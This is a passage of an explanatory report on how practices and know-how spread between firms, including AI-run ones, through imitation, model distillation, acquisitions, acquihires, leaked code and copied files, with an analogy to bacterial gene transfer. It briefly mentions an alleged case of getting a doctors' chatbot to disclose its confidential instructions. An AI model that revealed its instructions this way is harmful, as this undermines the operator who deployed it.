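Partial copies can do harm, so Csaszar and Siggelkow tested whether it is safest to copy as much as possible. They simulated groups of five firms, each making twelve choices. In every period, a firm tried each possible single change and adopted the best. When no single change helped, it copied a fixed number of randomly chosen practices from the best-performing firm in its group, then returned to single changes. They varied how many practices firms copied, how interdependent the practices were, and how many of the twelve affected performance in the same way for every firm. They averaged 1,000 runs for each setting.

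| Firms' circumstances | Interdependence | Best amount to copy, judged after 10 periods | Best amount, judged after 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | Low (K = 2) | Most practices, with little gain beyond eight | About five; copying more costs little |
| The same | High (K = 10) | Ten of the twelve; copying three is worse than copying none | An intermediate number |
| Different | Low or high | None | One to three if the firm copies without knowing which practices suit it, otherwise none |

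The most surprising result is in the second row, where the amount of copying that does worst in the short run does best in the long run. Three new practices clash with the nine that the firm already has, and they move it too far from its old position to get back easily. Copying ten does better at first because it brings in most of the practices that work together. Over 100 periods, however, a firm that copies everything stays on the leader's peak and stops searching, while copying a moderate number of practices moves a firm off its own peak and makes it search again.

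Csaszar and Siggelkow conclude that imitation can serve two purposes. A firm can use it to mimic a high performer, which requires large, accurate copies, or to break out of its own habits, which requires only a small disturbance followed by a lot of adjustment. They suggest, half seriously, that business books sold in airports could help managers in the second way even when the ideas in them are poor.

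Firms in different circumstances gain little from copying each other. Similarly, in the GDPevo experiments with simulated businesses, skills learned from one business's correct answers mostly lowered scores in another kind of business. The main exception is a module, a set of practices that interact with each other but hardly at all with the rest of the firm. Csaszar and Siggelkow's example is the US government's prisoner-transport airline, which could probably copy American Airlines' engine maintenance even though the two have little else in common.

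*The Dual Role of Modularity* (Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy, 2008) reports a simulation in which firms first innovate and then the weaker ones copy the stronger. Modular firms improved a great deal, but imitators soon caught up. Firms with a few links between their modules improved almost as much and kept their lead. By the same logic, an AI-run firm built from self-contained skills would be easy to improve one skill at a time but also easy to copy. A few dependencies between skills might protect it better than keeping any one skill secret.

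Copying errors can also help an imitator. In simulations from *The power of imperfect imitation* (Posen, Lee and Yi, 2013), firms with a limited ability to copy the market leader did better than perfect imitators and occasionally overtook firms that had been ahead of them. Csaszar and Siggelkow's results suggest that this happens because a perfect copy can at first only equal the original, while an imperfect one starts from a slightly different position, which may lead to a higher peak. The benefit depends on the firm continuing to search after it copies, and frequent borrowing may still break up sets of interdependent traits faster than selection can restore them.

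Imitators also have to decide whom to copy. *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* (Posen, Yi and Lee, 2019) compared firms that copied the best performer they could see with firms that copied the most common practices among those doing better than themselves. Copying the best performer worked better when the same practices suited everyone, while copying common practices worked better when markets differed, because it kept firms closer to others like themselves. But copying common practices also produced bandwagons, in which a bad practice spread because successful firms happened to have it and each new adopter made it look more typical.

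An agent that asks its language model what good shops do is probably closer to copying common practice, because the model learned from a great many descriptions of businesses. Ten shops with the same refund rule may also be weaker evidence for that rule than they seem. If nine of them copied it from the tenth, they add almost nothing to the case for it. *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful* (Eyster and Rabin, 2013) shows that people who imitate a common source develop correlated beliefs, and that a rational observer has to allow for the repetition.

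### Why firms grow alike

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell proposed in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organizations in the same field face three kinds of pressure to become similar. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from organizations that a firm depends on. A payment company might require every shop that uses it to keep the same fraud records. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads firms to copy others that appear successful or respectable. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because managers who went to the same schools and belong to the same associations tend to solve problems in the same way. Agents that run on the same model may also solve problems alike, because they have had the same training.

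Of the pressures that make firms alike, only mimetic pressure involves imitation, so resemblance is poor evidence of copying. Knowing which firm acted first helps a little. Csaszar and Siggelkow cite Heather Haveman's *Follow the Leader* (1993), on firms entering new markets, as evidence that leading firms serve as models for others. But leaders may just be the first to notice an opportunity that the rest would have found anyway. Shared arbitrary details are stronger evidence. Two shops that both refund within 48 hours may be responding to the same customers, but if both policies contain the same misspelled product name, the policies almost certainly share a source.

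*AI as a Centripetal Technology* (Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Liu and others in which restaurants' social media posts became more alike in wording, grammar and meaning once the restaurants had access to ChatGPT. When Italy banned ChatGPT in spring 2023, the similarity of the affected restaurants' posts fell at once by 2–15%, and customers engaged with them more. The shared tool explains this better than imitation does, because the ban would have given restaurants that were copying each other no reason to stop. Anyone who finds two AI-run firms behaving alike should therefore check whether they rent the same model before suspecting imitation.

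Firms that imitate each other may not end up alike. *When mimicry leads to divergence* points out that several firms can copy different parts of the same competitor's strategy. Posen and Martignoni (2018) argue in *Revisiting the imitation assumption* that imitation can even widen performance differences between firms, contrary to what most theories of strategy assume.

### Distillation

AI developers have a way of imitating a rival's model without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to give similar ones. A developer that owns both models can also use the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word, but a competitor usually sees only the finished text. In that case the training reduces this quantity:

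L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of n questions, yᵢ is the teacher's answer, and p_θ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, would give the same answer. The formula does not include the teacher's weights. The student learns to match the teacher on the questions the developer chose, but may behave quite differently on others. It can also pick up traits that nobody notices in the answers.

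The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, gives examples of researchers using OpenAI's models to train others. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and compiled 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In a paper from February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating teams of programming agents, and these plans helped train a smaller model to organize such teams. Ways of dividing up work can therefore pass from one company's model to another's without either company disclosing how it is organized.

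Distillation is a standard technique and is not in itself illegal. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* (2026), in January 2025 OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of unauthorized distillation, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of the same. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that the three labs held over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

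In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. Some of its details are doubtful. It dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025.

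China's government rejected the accusations, and its commerce ministry replied that US companies had extensively distilled Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) gives one reported example, relaying a claim in the South China Morning Post that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

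How much Chinese developers owe to distillation is also disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the developers' work said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The strongest sign of dependence is a delay at Z.AI. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the company had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had improved their safeguards against distillation. But this comes from one unnamed source and concerns one model. The same month, Z.AI released GLM-5.4 and said that a new design let it match models about three to four times its size.

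The US has responded in several ways. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over covert distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 uses licence requirements to try to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in overseas data centres. The rule restricts the computing power developers need to train any large model, whether or not they use distillation.

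The advisory recommends that AI companies detect suspected copiers, share information about them and subtly alter the answers they receive. In the earlier example, altered answers would lower the imitator's 90% accuracy without revealing which choices are wrong. They could also hurt ordinary customers. One warning sign in the advisory is a new account that immediately uses as much as it is allowed, and a newly founded firm with dozens of agents might fit that description. The firm could then base decisions on answers that its supplier had deliberately made worse.

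### What AI agents lose when they rewrite

Few AI-run firms will train a model to imitate a competitor. Most would have an agent read about a practice and write its own version. Two sets of experiments suggest how this process affects the content, although neither used business practices.

In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, Johansen and Baumann (2025) simulated AI agents imitating Danish news. They started from 104,761 articles published in 2022 and measured how much articles on the same topic differed in meaning. Danish coverage is fairly uniform because many outlets use the same news agency's text. When each agent imitated a single article, coverage became more diverse. In a second, more varied set of news, the same instructions made coverage less diverse. Both results held for three language models.

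By analogy, if hundreds of shops all use one template, owners who rebuild it from a description may introduce some variety. Where shops already differ, the same process may make them more alike. But added variety is not necessarily an improvement. DeepSeek-V3.2 left out the names of people, places and organizations at more than twice the rate of human journalists adapting the same sources. Its articles may have differed partly because each left out different facts. When the researchers tested different instructions with this model on the actual Danish news, all of them increased diversity except those that asked for minimal edits, which is the closest a rewriter comes to copying a file.

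In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) followed texts through 100 retellings. They gave an AI agent a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, with 26 details marked for tracking, and asked it to share the important parts with the next agent. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message, and all ran on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. The researchers repeated the chain 100 times.

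On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived, and nearly all the loss came in the first 20 retellings. The city's name always survived, and sums of money and quantities usually did. Hedges, quotations, percentages and durations had half-lives of one to three retellings. The text shrank to about 50 words. A final agent, asked to rewrite the message for a human reader, did not restore the lost details.

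The agents also changed how certain the texts sounded. In another experiment, they retold ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely sure. After 100 retellings, nearly all the difference had gone, and every version expressed moderate confidence. Retelling a balanced text on data privacy left, on average, fewer than one of its three points of view and added numbered lists. People who read the retold texts found them more polished and credible than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

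Asking the agents to share "the important parts" invited them to shorten, and telling them to keep every condition and figure would probably preserve more. A firm imitating a rival would also go through far fewer than 100 retellings. But since hedges and conditions disappear first, two or three may be enough to lose them. Suppose a shop has noted that refunding up to $50 without approval seems to reduce complaints, that it tested this for only two months, and that the policy doesn't apply to customers with three recent claims. After a few retellings, all that remains may be that refunds of up to $50 reduce complaints. This version keeps the $50 limit but loses the exception that kept the policy affordable and the warning that the evidence was thin. If the exception and the limit depend on each other, as in Rivkin's model with a high K, the shortened rule could be worse than having no rule.

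An agent that copies the file avoids this, since the hundredth copy is identical to the first and a hash can confirm it. But the file also includes everything that suited only the original firm, such as its limits, its suppliers and its guesses about its customers. A recipient working from a description without those details has to choose its own, which can be an advantage when the two firms are very different, as long as the recipient tests what it builds.

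## Acquisitions, hired staff and taken configurations

A firm that copies a rival from the outside has to guess at what it can't see. It can avoid this by buying the rival, hiring the people who built it or obtaining its files. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from companies staffed by people. No one seems to have studied one AI-run firm buying another, although Skyfall AI buys ordinary small businesses and has its agents run them.

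### What survives an acquisition

An acquisition changes who owns a firm but need not change what the firm does. In *Managing Acquisitions* (1991), Philippe Haspeslagh and David Jemison classified acquisitions by how far the buyer integrates the two companies. In absorption, the buyer fully merges the target into its own operations. In preservation, it lets the target run separately. In symbiosis, the two companies start out separate and gradually combine.

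Suppose an AI-run shop buys a smaller rival that is much better at catching fraud. If the buyer absorbs the rival, it moves the customers and stock to its own agents and shuts the rival's agents down. The buyer is bigger but works as before, and the fraud skill is lost unless somebody copied it first. If the buyer leaves the rival alone, all the rival's traits survive, but the buyer gets no better at catching fraud. If the two firms blend, the buyer takes the fraud skill and the rival might take the buyer's way of handling deliveries. Blending passes the most traits between the firms but also carries the most risk, because either trait may depend on others that were not transferred.

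Acquisitions among human firms often blend the two companies' resources. Laurence Capron, Pierre Dussauge and Will Mitchell surveyed managers at the buying companies about 253 acquisitions within the same industry in Europe and North America between 1988 and 1992. Their 1998 paper found that resources such as research and marketing skills moved in both directions, mostly from whichever company was stronger in them. Capron's 1999 follow-up found that redeploying resources could improve performance, but that redeploying the target's resources carried a significant risk of damaging it. The survey didn't include the targets' views.

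Small technology companies seem especially easy to damage when they are acquired. Phanish Puranam, Harbir Singh and Maurizio Zollo reported in 2006 that acquired companies were less likely to launch new products immediately after being folded into the buyer's structure. The harm faded as the acquired company's products matured.

Unlike these buyers, the buyer of an AI-run firm can save a complete copy of the target's configuration before changing anything, and go back to it if the blend fails. A company whose best engineers resign during a merger can't get them back this way. But the copy restores only the files, and customers who left during the merger may not return.

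### How much of the buyer's management a factory takes on

The best measurements of how acquisitions transfer traits between firms come from American factories. In *Management Practices and Mergers and Acquisitions*, Bai, Jin and Serfling (2018) used a Census Bureau survey with 16 questions about how a plant monitors production, sets targets, and rewards or dismisses staff. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1. For example, tracking ten or more performance indicators scored 1, and tracking none scored 0. A plant's management score was the average of these scores.

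The sample contained about 14,000 plants, of which 14% changed owner between 2006 and 2010. The researchers compared how much the scores changed:

effect = (change at plants with a new owner) − (change at similar plants that kept their owner)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of industry-wide changes over the same period. After adjusting for features such as size, union membership and managers' education, the effect of a new owner was 0.024. The average score across the sample started at 0.59 and rose by about 0.10 over the five years, so a new owner added roughly a quarter to the improvement already under way.

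The practices seem to have come from the buyer. Firms with high scores tended to buy plants with lower ones, and afterwards the gap between the purchased plant and the buyer's other plants narrowed. Purchased plants' scores improved more when the buyer started with a higher score, when both sides were in the same industry, and when fewer layers separated the factory floor from the plant's manager. Plants whose scores rose more also improved more in productivity and other measures of performance.

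A rising score between 2005 and 2010 did not predict a sale between 2011 and 2014, which is evidence against the possibility that buyers chose plants that were already improving. The researchers tested this on later sales because they had no scores from before 2005. One weakness is that managers reported their 2005 practices from memory in 2010, though allowing for this changed the results very little. Another is that plants score higher for practices that are specific, formal and frequent, which may not always be best. Bai and colleagues call such practices "structured" in the abstract of the version they published in 2022.

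An older study, U.S. Department of Commerce (1995), covered all 28,407 plants in American food manufacturing between 1977 and 1987. It found, by contrast, that buyers mostly chose plants that were already more productive than average, except among large plants. Plants also became more productive after a sale. The two studies measured different things in different decades, so both can be right. Together they suggest that some buyers look for a plant they can improve and others for one worth copying.

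Plants with the same owner can still be managed very differently. Using the same census survey and its 2015 successor, Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) found in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* that 40% of the variation in management practices lay between plants of the same firm. A head office can issue a rule, but each plant's managers still have to adopt it. The owner of fifty AI-run shops could overwrite the same file in all fifty in an afternoon. Transfer after an acquisition could therefore be much faster and more complete than in these factories. It would also remove the check that plant managers provide when they resist a new practice, sometimes for good reason.

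### Buying firms to rebuild them on one platform

Some investors now buy service companies for their customers and install their own AI system to do much of the work. PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* calls these buyers AI roll-ups, from the finance term for merging many small companies into a large one. Their companies still employ many people, so few if any are AI-run firms in the strict sense, but they show how one configuration can spread by purchase.

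The accounting company Current has bought 48 local firms. Its owner, Thrive Holdings, worked with OpenAI engineers to build an agent that prepares tax returns. Thrive's executives say the system is up to 98% accurate at data entry. In Britain, Dwelly buys rental agencies and moves them to one platform for screening tenants, collecting rent and arranging repairs. The company says one property manager can now look after more than 300 homes, up from about 100.

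General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, funds several of these companies and promotes the model in *The Future of Services* (2025). The report says that Dwelly doubled operating profit margins at agencies "where their technology is fully deployed". This may leave out agencies where installation went badly and is still unfinished. The report also has no comparison group like the one in the factory study.

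Long Lake Management, founded in 2023, has made the largest purchase so far. On May 4, 2026, it agreed to pay about $6.3 billion for American Express Global Business Travel (Amex GBT), which arranges travel for companies. Shareholders approved the sale on August 3 and it has since closed, according to TourMaG's *Amex GBT rachetée par Long Lake, spécialisée dans l'IA*. The New York Stock Exchange no longer lists Amex GBT's shares. Long Lake had bought 18 businesses by August 2025, and Vangelista, in *Long Lake completa l'acquisizione di Amex GBT*, counts Amex GBT as its 35th acquisition.

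Long Lake plans to build the company's work around Nexus, its AI platform, which connects whichever language model it uses to each business's own data and procedures. Its chief executive, Alexander Taubman, estimated in an interview that about 80% of the platform's infrastructure is the same in every industry. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Alexander Taubman*, a digest of that interview, lists community management, architecture, personnel services and specialist tax work among those industries. If Taubman's estimate is right, an architecture practice and a tax adviser with no common history now share most of the system their staff use.

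A roll-up is a one-way transfer when the platform changes the firms it enters and they don't change it. Give each firm a number x for how it does some task, such as the hours it spends on a tax return, and let p be the platform's number. If installing the platform closes a share m of the gap, the firm's new number is

x′ = x + m(p − x)

The difference between any two firms in the group then shrinks to 1 − m times its previous size. If m is 0.5, three rounds of updates leave one-eighth of the original difference, and if m is 1, a single installation leaves none. Population geneticists use the same formula for an island that receives migrants from a continent. The continent's genes gradually replace the island's, but the island is too small to affect the continent.

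Suppose the platform prepares a return faster than 45 of 48 accounting firms do, but slower than the other three. Installing it at all 48 shortens the average time, but the group loses its three fastest procedures unless someone examined them first. As with a live dependency, competition among the firms then can't improve how they prepare returns, because they all use the same procedure.

By Long Lake's own account, the transfer seems less one-sided. Taubman says that its engineers sit with staff in the acquired companies and build tools for problems they find there, so a method from one firm could enter the platform and reach the others. Another route from acquired company to buyer opened in October 2026, when Amex GBT's chief executive, Paul Abbott, left to become an operating partner at Long Lake, according to La Tribune de l'Hôtellerie's *Drew Crawley nommé CEO d'Amex GBT, Paul Abbott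 rejoint Long Lake* (2026). A buyer could also install its platform in half of its firms first and compare them with the rest.

Know-how can also pass between roll-ups that share an investor, even if neither has bought the other. General Catalyst says the founders it funds meet often and learn from one another while building similar companies. Nobody has measured how much know-how spreads this way.

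### Hiring the founders and licensing the technology

A buyer that wants only part of a company can hire its leading people and license its technology while the company continues to exist. Lawyers and investors haven't settled on a name for this arrangement. Hutchinson (2026) uses "pracquisition" and lists "reverse acquihire" and "HALO", short for "hire and license out", as alternatives. Kazimirov (2025), in *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, prefers "quasi-merger" and distinguishes it from an ordinary acquihire, in which a company buys a start-up mainly for its engineers. In a quasi-merger the start-up survives and keeps its intellectual property, so the larger company needs a licence to use it.

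The terms below for the 2024 deals come from American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Those for the later deals come mainly from a letter by US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal and two National Law Review articles.

| Deal | Reported terms | Who moved |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection AI, March 2024 | $620 million for a licence, and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring | The founders and 70 employees |
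| Amazon and Adept AI, June 2024 | A start-up valued at over $1 billion | The founders and about 66% of employees |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | About $14 billion, including a minority stake | Leading staff |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion with a non-exclusive licence | The chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion to Groq and $3 billion to staff who moved | The chief executive, the chief operating officer and engineers |

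The main attraction of acquihires for buyers is speed, according to an economist on a panel summarized in Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets*. The buyer also avoids the target's debts and unwanted business, and generally doesn't have to give US competition authorities the advance notice that a merger requires. It is not yet settled whether acquihires count as mergers anyway. National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* reports David Wong's argument that a team's skills are an asset, and that US competition law already covers acquisitions of assets.

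An investigation and a lawsuit over Groq, which makes chips for running AI, may help to answer it. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its licensing deal with Groq to escape review, according to two unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*. They expected a fine at most, and said the department might find no wrongdoing. In October 2026 two former Groq engineers sued the company's directors, alleging that the directors had passed its technology and workforce to Nvidia without a shareholder vote. The engineers also say the deal's structure cost about $3.5 billion in double taxation. National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq’s “It’s Really Not a Merger” Business Deal Draws Delaware Fiduciary-Duty Suit* quotes the columnist Matt Levine, who doubts that shareholders did badly, since buyers in ordinary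 mergers also pay key employees extra.

These deals transfer both technology and staff. Under a non-exclusive licence, the donor can still use the technology and sell it to others, much as a bacterium keeps a copy of a plasmid it passes on. But the donor loses whatever the departing staff knew and had not written down. Donors fare differently after such deals. Groq still sells cloud computing and was raising $350 million in August 2026. Kazimirov warns that under an exclusive licence the start-up may survive as a largely ineffectual company, with its best developers gone and its technology tied up.

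Within days of Google's deal, another programming start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including the product, the brand and the remaining staff. Some of Windsurf's know-how is now at Google and some at Cognition, so anyone tracing descent would have to decide which company is its successor.

An AI-run firm would have few people for a buyer to hire. Its agents run on a model that competitors can usually rent, so a licence to copy the configuration would give the buyer most of what a hiring deal is meant to obtain, and the seller's agents would keep working. The licence would not transfer the knowledge of the person who wrote the configuration and remembers why each rule is there. For example, a file may contain a $50 refund limit without recording the six other limits that failed.

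### What people take with them to a new job

Engineers who changed jobs carried know-how between firms long before companies made deals to acquire it. Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu used patents to follow engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. *Learning-by-Hiring*, their 2003 paper, found that the hiring firm was more likely to build on the old employer's knowledge when the engineer's expertise was far from the hiring firm's own and when the engineer worked outside its core technology. Firms less set in their ways also learned more, which suggests that established ways of working limit what a firm learns from a new hire.

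Even excellent people may do worse after a move. In a 2008 paper, Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda studied star analysts at investment banks, whom clients ranked every year. Stars who changed employers performed worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was largest among those who moved alone or went to a weaker bank. Stars who moved with teammates showed no significant decline, as one would expect if colleagues' work is interdependent. This interdependence also helps to explain why Microsoft hired 70 of Inflection's employees and not only its founders.

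The law affects how often people move between firms. A non-compete clause forbids an employee to join a rival for some time after leaving. California refuses to enforce most such clauses, and Michigan also did until 1985, when its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident. In a 2009 study, Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming compared inventors in Michigan with those in states that still refused enforcement. They found that the change reduced job moves by about 8%, and by more for inventors whose skills were specific to one firm or a narrow field. Because the legislature hadn't set out to change inventors' mobility, the comparison is unusually good evidence that enforcement caused the drop.

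The Federal Trade Commission voted in 2024 to ban most non-competes nationwide, but a Texas court struck the rule down before it took effect, and the commission stopped defending it in September 2025. American rules therefore still differ from state to state. Non-competes would do little to slow transfer between AI-run firms, because they bind people and most of such a firm's knowledge is in files.

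### Leaked code and copied files

Firms protect files mainly by keeping them secret, and one mistake can permanently end that secrecy. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming agent, Claude Code, in a file on a public software registry (StationLM lists the release in a digest of technology news). The code showed how the agent works with its tools and instructions but did not include the underlying model's weights. Developers posted copies on GitHub within hours, and some began rewriting the program in other languages.

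Anthropic asked GitHub to remove the leaked copies, and GitHub disabled a network of about 8,100 repositories. That number is a poor measure of the leak because the network included copies of material Anthropic had published on purpose. The company soon narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies of it. Even the smaller figure shows how quickly a leaked configuration can spread, and it excludes copies on private computers. A takedown also does little about rewritten versions, which may share no text with the original.

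A firm whose files have leaked or left with an employee may be able to sue over trade secrets. Under US federal law, information qualifies if it is valuable because others don't know it and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Independent invention and reverse engineering don't count as theft. It is unclear whether an agent's instructions qualify, since agents sometimes reveal them to customers. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, for allegedly getting the chatbot to disclose its confidential instructions.

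Courts have more experience with employees who copy files when they leave. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. xAI then sued OpenAI, and in February 2026 the same judge dismissed the complaint, with permission to amend it, because it described the conduct of departing employees but no wrongdoing by OpenAI. So a court may act quickly against a person accused of taking files, but the hiring firm faces liability only if there is evidence that it encouraged the taking or used the files.

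Individuals who steal trade secrets can also be prosecuted. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI computing systems while involved with technology companies in China. Ding's files and xAI's concerned how models are built and the computers that run them, and neither case decided how the law treats the instructions and skills of an AI-run firm.

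Such a firm would also have trouble obeying an order to give up what it had taken. It could use a stolen skill's hash to find exact copies and delete them. But if its agents had used the skill for three months, they would have written notes about what worked, and those notes might contain much of the skill in different words.

### What merges cheaply and what doesn't

A firm that buys or otherwise obtains another firm's files can add them to its own in seconds, but checking that the two sets agree takes longer. If each firm has 100 instructions, there are 10,000 pairs to compare between them. If only one pair in a thousand conflicts, the merged firm has ten contradictions, such as a promise to refund at once and a rule to hold refunds for a fraud check. Paperclip's rename, skip and replace rules wouldn't catch these, because they compare only names. An agent could search for contradictions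 before the merger, but in many cases a person still has to decide which rule the merged firm should follow.

Memory is harder to merge than instructions because notes depend on the context in which they were written. The agents at two merging shops may both have recorded that urgent orders should go through "the second warehouse". Both notes could be correct for their own shop but refer to different buildings. An agent with two firms' records also has more to overlook. Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, had to be reminded of its own written policy.

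Combining two safe sets of permissions can create a dangerous one. Suppose the buyer's accounts agent can pay suppliers but not add new ones, and the target's purchasing agent can add suppliers but not pay them. These limits protect each firm against payments to invented suppliers. If the merged company gives both sets of access to one agent, that agent can invent a supplier and pay it, even though nobody changed a rule.

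Whether a buyer keeps a firm's contracts depends on how it acquired the firm and on whether the other parties consent. When a buyer purchases a company's shares, the contracts usually continue because the company that signed them still exists, though some let the other side withdraw after a change of owner. PYMNTS reported that American Express's agreement to license its brand stayed in place through the sale of Amex GBT.

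Taubman gives the only rough timings for this work at a company that does it repeatedly. In Long Lake's earliest acquisitions, Nexus took more than a year to show its potential, but it now saves some time within days of a new acquisition. Changing the whole business still takes two to five years, including mapping how each company operates, cleaning its data and connecting its systems. Some of that delay comes from retraining people and would shrink in an AI-run firm, but the data would be just as messy.

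## Whether firms still have family trees

Suppose an AI-run shop began as a copy of another shop. It later imported a refund skill from a public template, worked out a rival's pricing rules by observing it from the outside, and bought another firm for its fraud checks. The shop has one founding parent, but its traits come from four sources. If most firms have histories like this, a family tree may reveal little about where their traits came from.

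Nobody seems to have drawn a family tree of AI-run firms. The best evidence on whether one would be meaningful comes from bacteria, human cultures and AI models. Researchers have argued for decades about family trees and horizontal transfer in bacteria and cultures, and developers of AI models often name the model they started from.

### How shared changes reveal a tree

Researchers infer a family tree from changes that only some members share. Suppose five shops, A to E, descend from one original. All five use the original's greeting, which shows that they are related but not which are closest. A, B and C also hold any order over $500 for review, and only A and B misspell the name of one product. The simplest explanation is that an ancestor of A, B and C added the review rule, and a later ancestor of just A and B made the spelling mistake. That would make A and B a smaller branch within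 the branch that contains A, B and C.

Real traits rarely fit neatly into nested groups, so computer programs search for the tree that requires the fewest changes, or the one that makes the data most probable.

Transfer between firms breaks the nesting. If D imports A's product list, then A, B and D share the spelling mistake while A, B and C share the review rule. These groups overlap but neither contains the other, so no tree can have both as branches. The program will still draw a tree, and if D imports enough of A's files, it will appear next to A, as if the two had a recent common ancestor.

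### The four-combination test

Two yes-or-no traits are enough to expose a conflict. Suppose some firms order stock on Tuesdays and some sign their emails "Your friends at the shop". Assume that their common ancestor did neither, that each habit arose once, and that firms got it only from their parents and never dropped it. The firms that order on Tuesdays then make up one branch of the tree, and so do the firms with the sign-off. Two branches are either separate or one lies inside the other, which limits the combinations that can exist:

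| Tuesday orders | Sign-off | Branches are separate | Sign-off branch inside Tuesday branch | Tuesday branch inside sign-off branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Yes | No | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| No | Yes | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| Yes | Yes | Impossible | Possible | Possible |

Every arrangement rules out one of the four possible combinations of two habits. If all four turn up, at least one assumption is false, because some firm took a habit from an unrelated firm, dropped one, or invented one that already existed elsewhere. The same reasoning works if the ancestor already had one of the habits, because the branch then consists of the firms that lost it. Geneticists call this the four-gamete test, after the word for egg and sperm cells.

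In bacteria, a failed test usually means transfer, because the same DNA letter seldom mutates twice. *Whole genome phylogenies reflect the distributions of recombination rates* (Sakoparnig, Field and van Nimwegen, 2021) estimated that in *E. coli* only 2–6% of the positions with two variants had changed more than once. AI-run firms would probably repeat each other's inventions far more often, since many give the same problems to the same model. The test would therefore work best on arbitrary details, such as a refund limit of $47.

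Passing the test is weak evidence that no transfer took place. Nearly 90% of pairs of distant positions in the *E. coli* data passed, mainly because most variants each occur in only a few strains, and such small groups seldom overlap. Checking many traits together is a much stricter test.

### What bacterial trees record

Sakoparnig and colleagues sequenced 91 wild *E. coli* strains from a riverbank in Minnesota, added a laboratory strain, and lined up the 2.76 million DNA letters that all 92 share. They then moved along the genome and noted each point where the variants no longer fitted the same tree. Even after they discarded the 5% of variable positions that clashed most with their neighbours, to allow for repeated mutations, the tree had to change at least 34,030 times. A stretch that fits one tree is typically less than 100 letters long, much shorter than a gene.

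From this they calculated how much DNA the strains had replaced. One import can change the tree at most twice, where it starts and where it ends, so there were at least 17,015 imports. The average import was about 31,000 letters long:

17,015 × 31,000 / 2,756,541 ≈ 190

So imported DNA has overwritten the average position at least 190 times across the strains' history. In about 80% of pairs of strains, no DNA remains that both strains inherited from their last common ancestor by cell division alone.

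Even so, a tree built from a random half of the genome looks much like one built from all of it. Many biologists had taken this stability as evidence that the tree shows descent and that the effects of transfer average out. Sakoparnig and colleagues tested this by deleting every variable position that agreed with the tree and rebuilding it from the rest. They got almost the same tree, even though the remaining data almost entirely contradicted it.

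A tree that the researchers built from 40 people's genomes suggests why. Most people with ancestors from the same region ended up on the same branch, because people have mostly had children with others who lived nearby. The tree can't show a single line of descent, since everyone has two parents. Sakoparnig and colleagues argue that the *E. coli* tree likewise shows which strains have exchanged DNA most often. They found the same pattern in four of the five other species they examined. The exception was the tuberculosis bacterium, which rarely if ever takes in foreign DNA.

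If firms behave like *E. coli*, a stable tree could be misleading. Shops that get their skills from the same marketplace could form a clear branch even if none of them descended from another.

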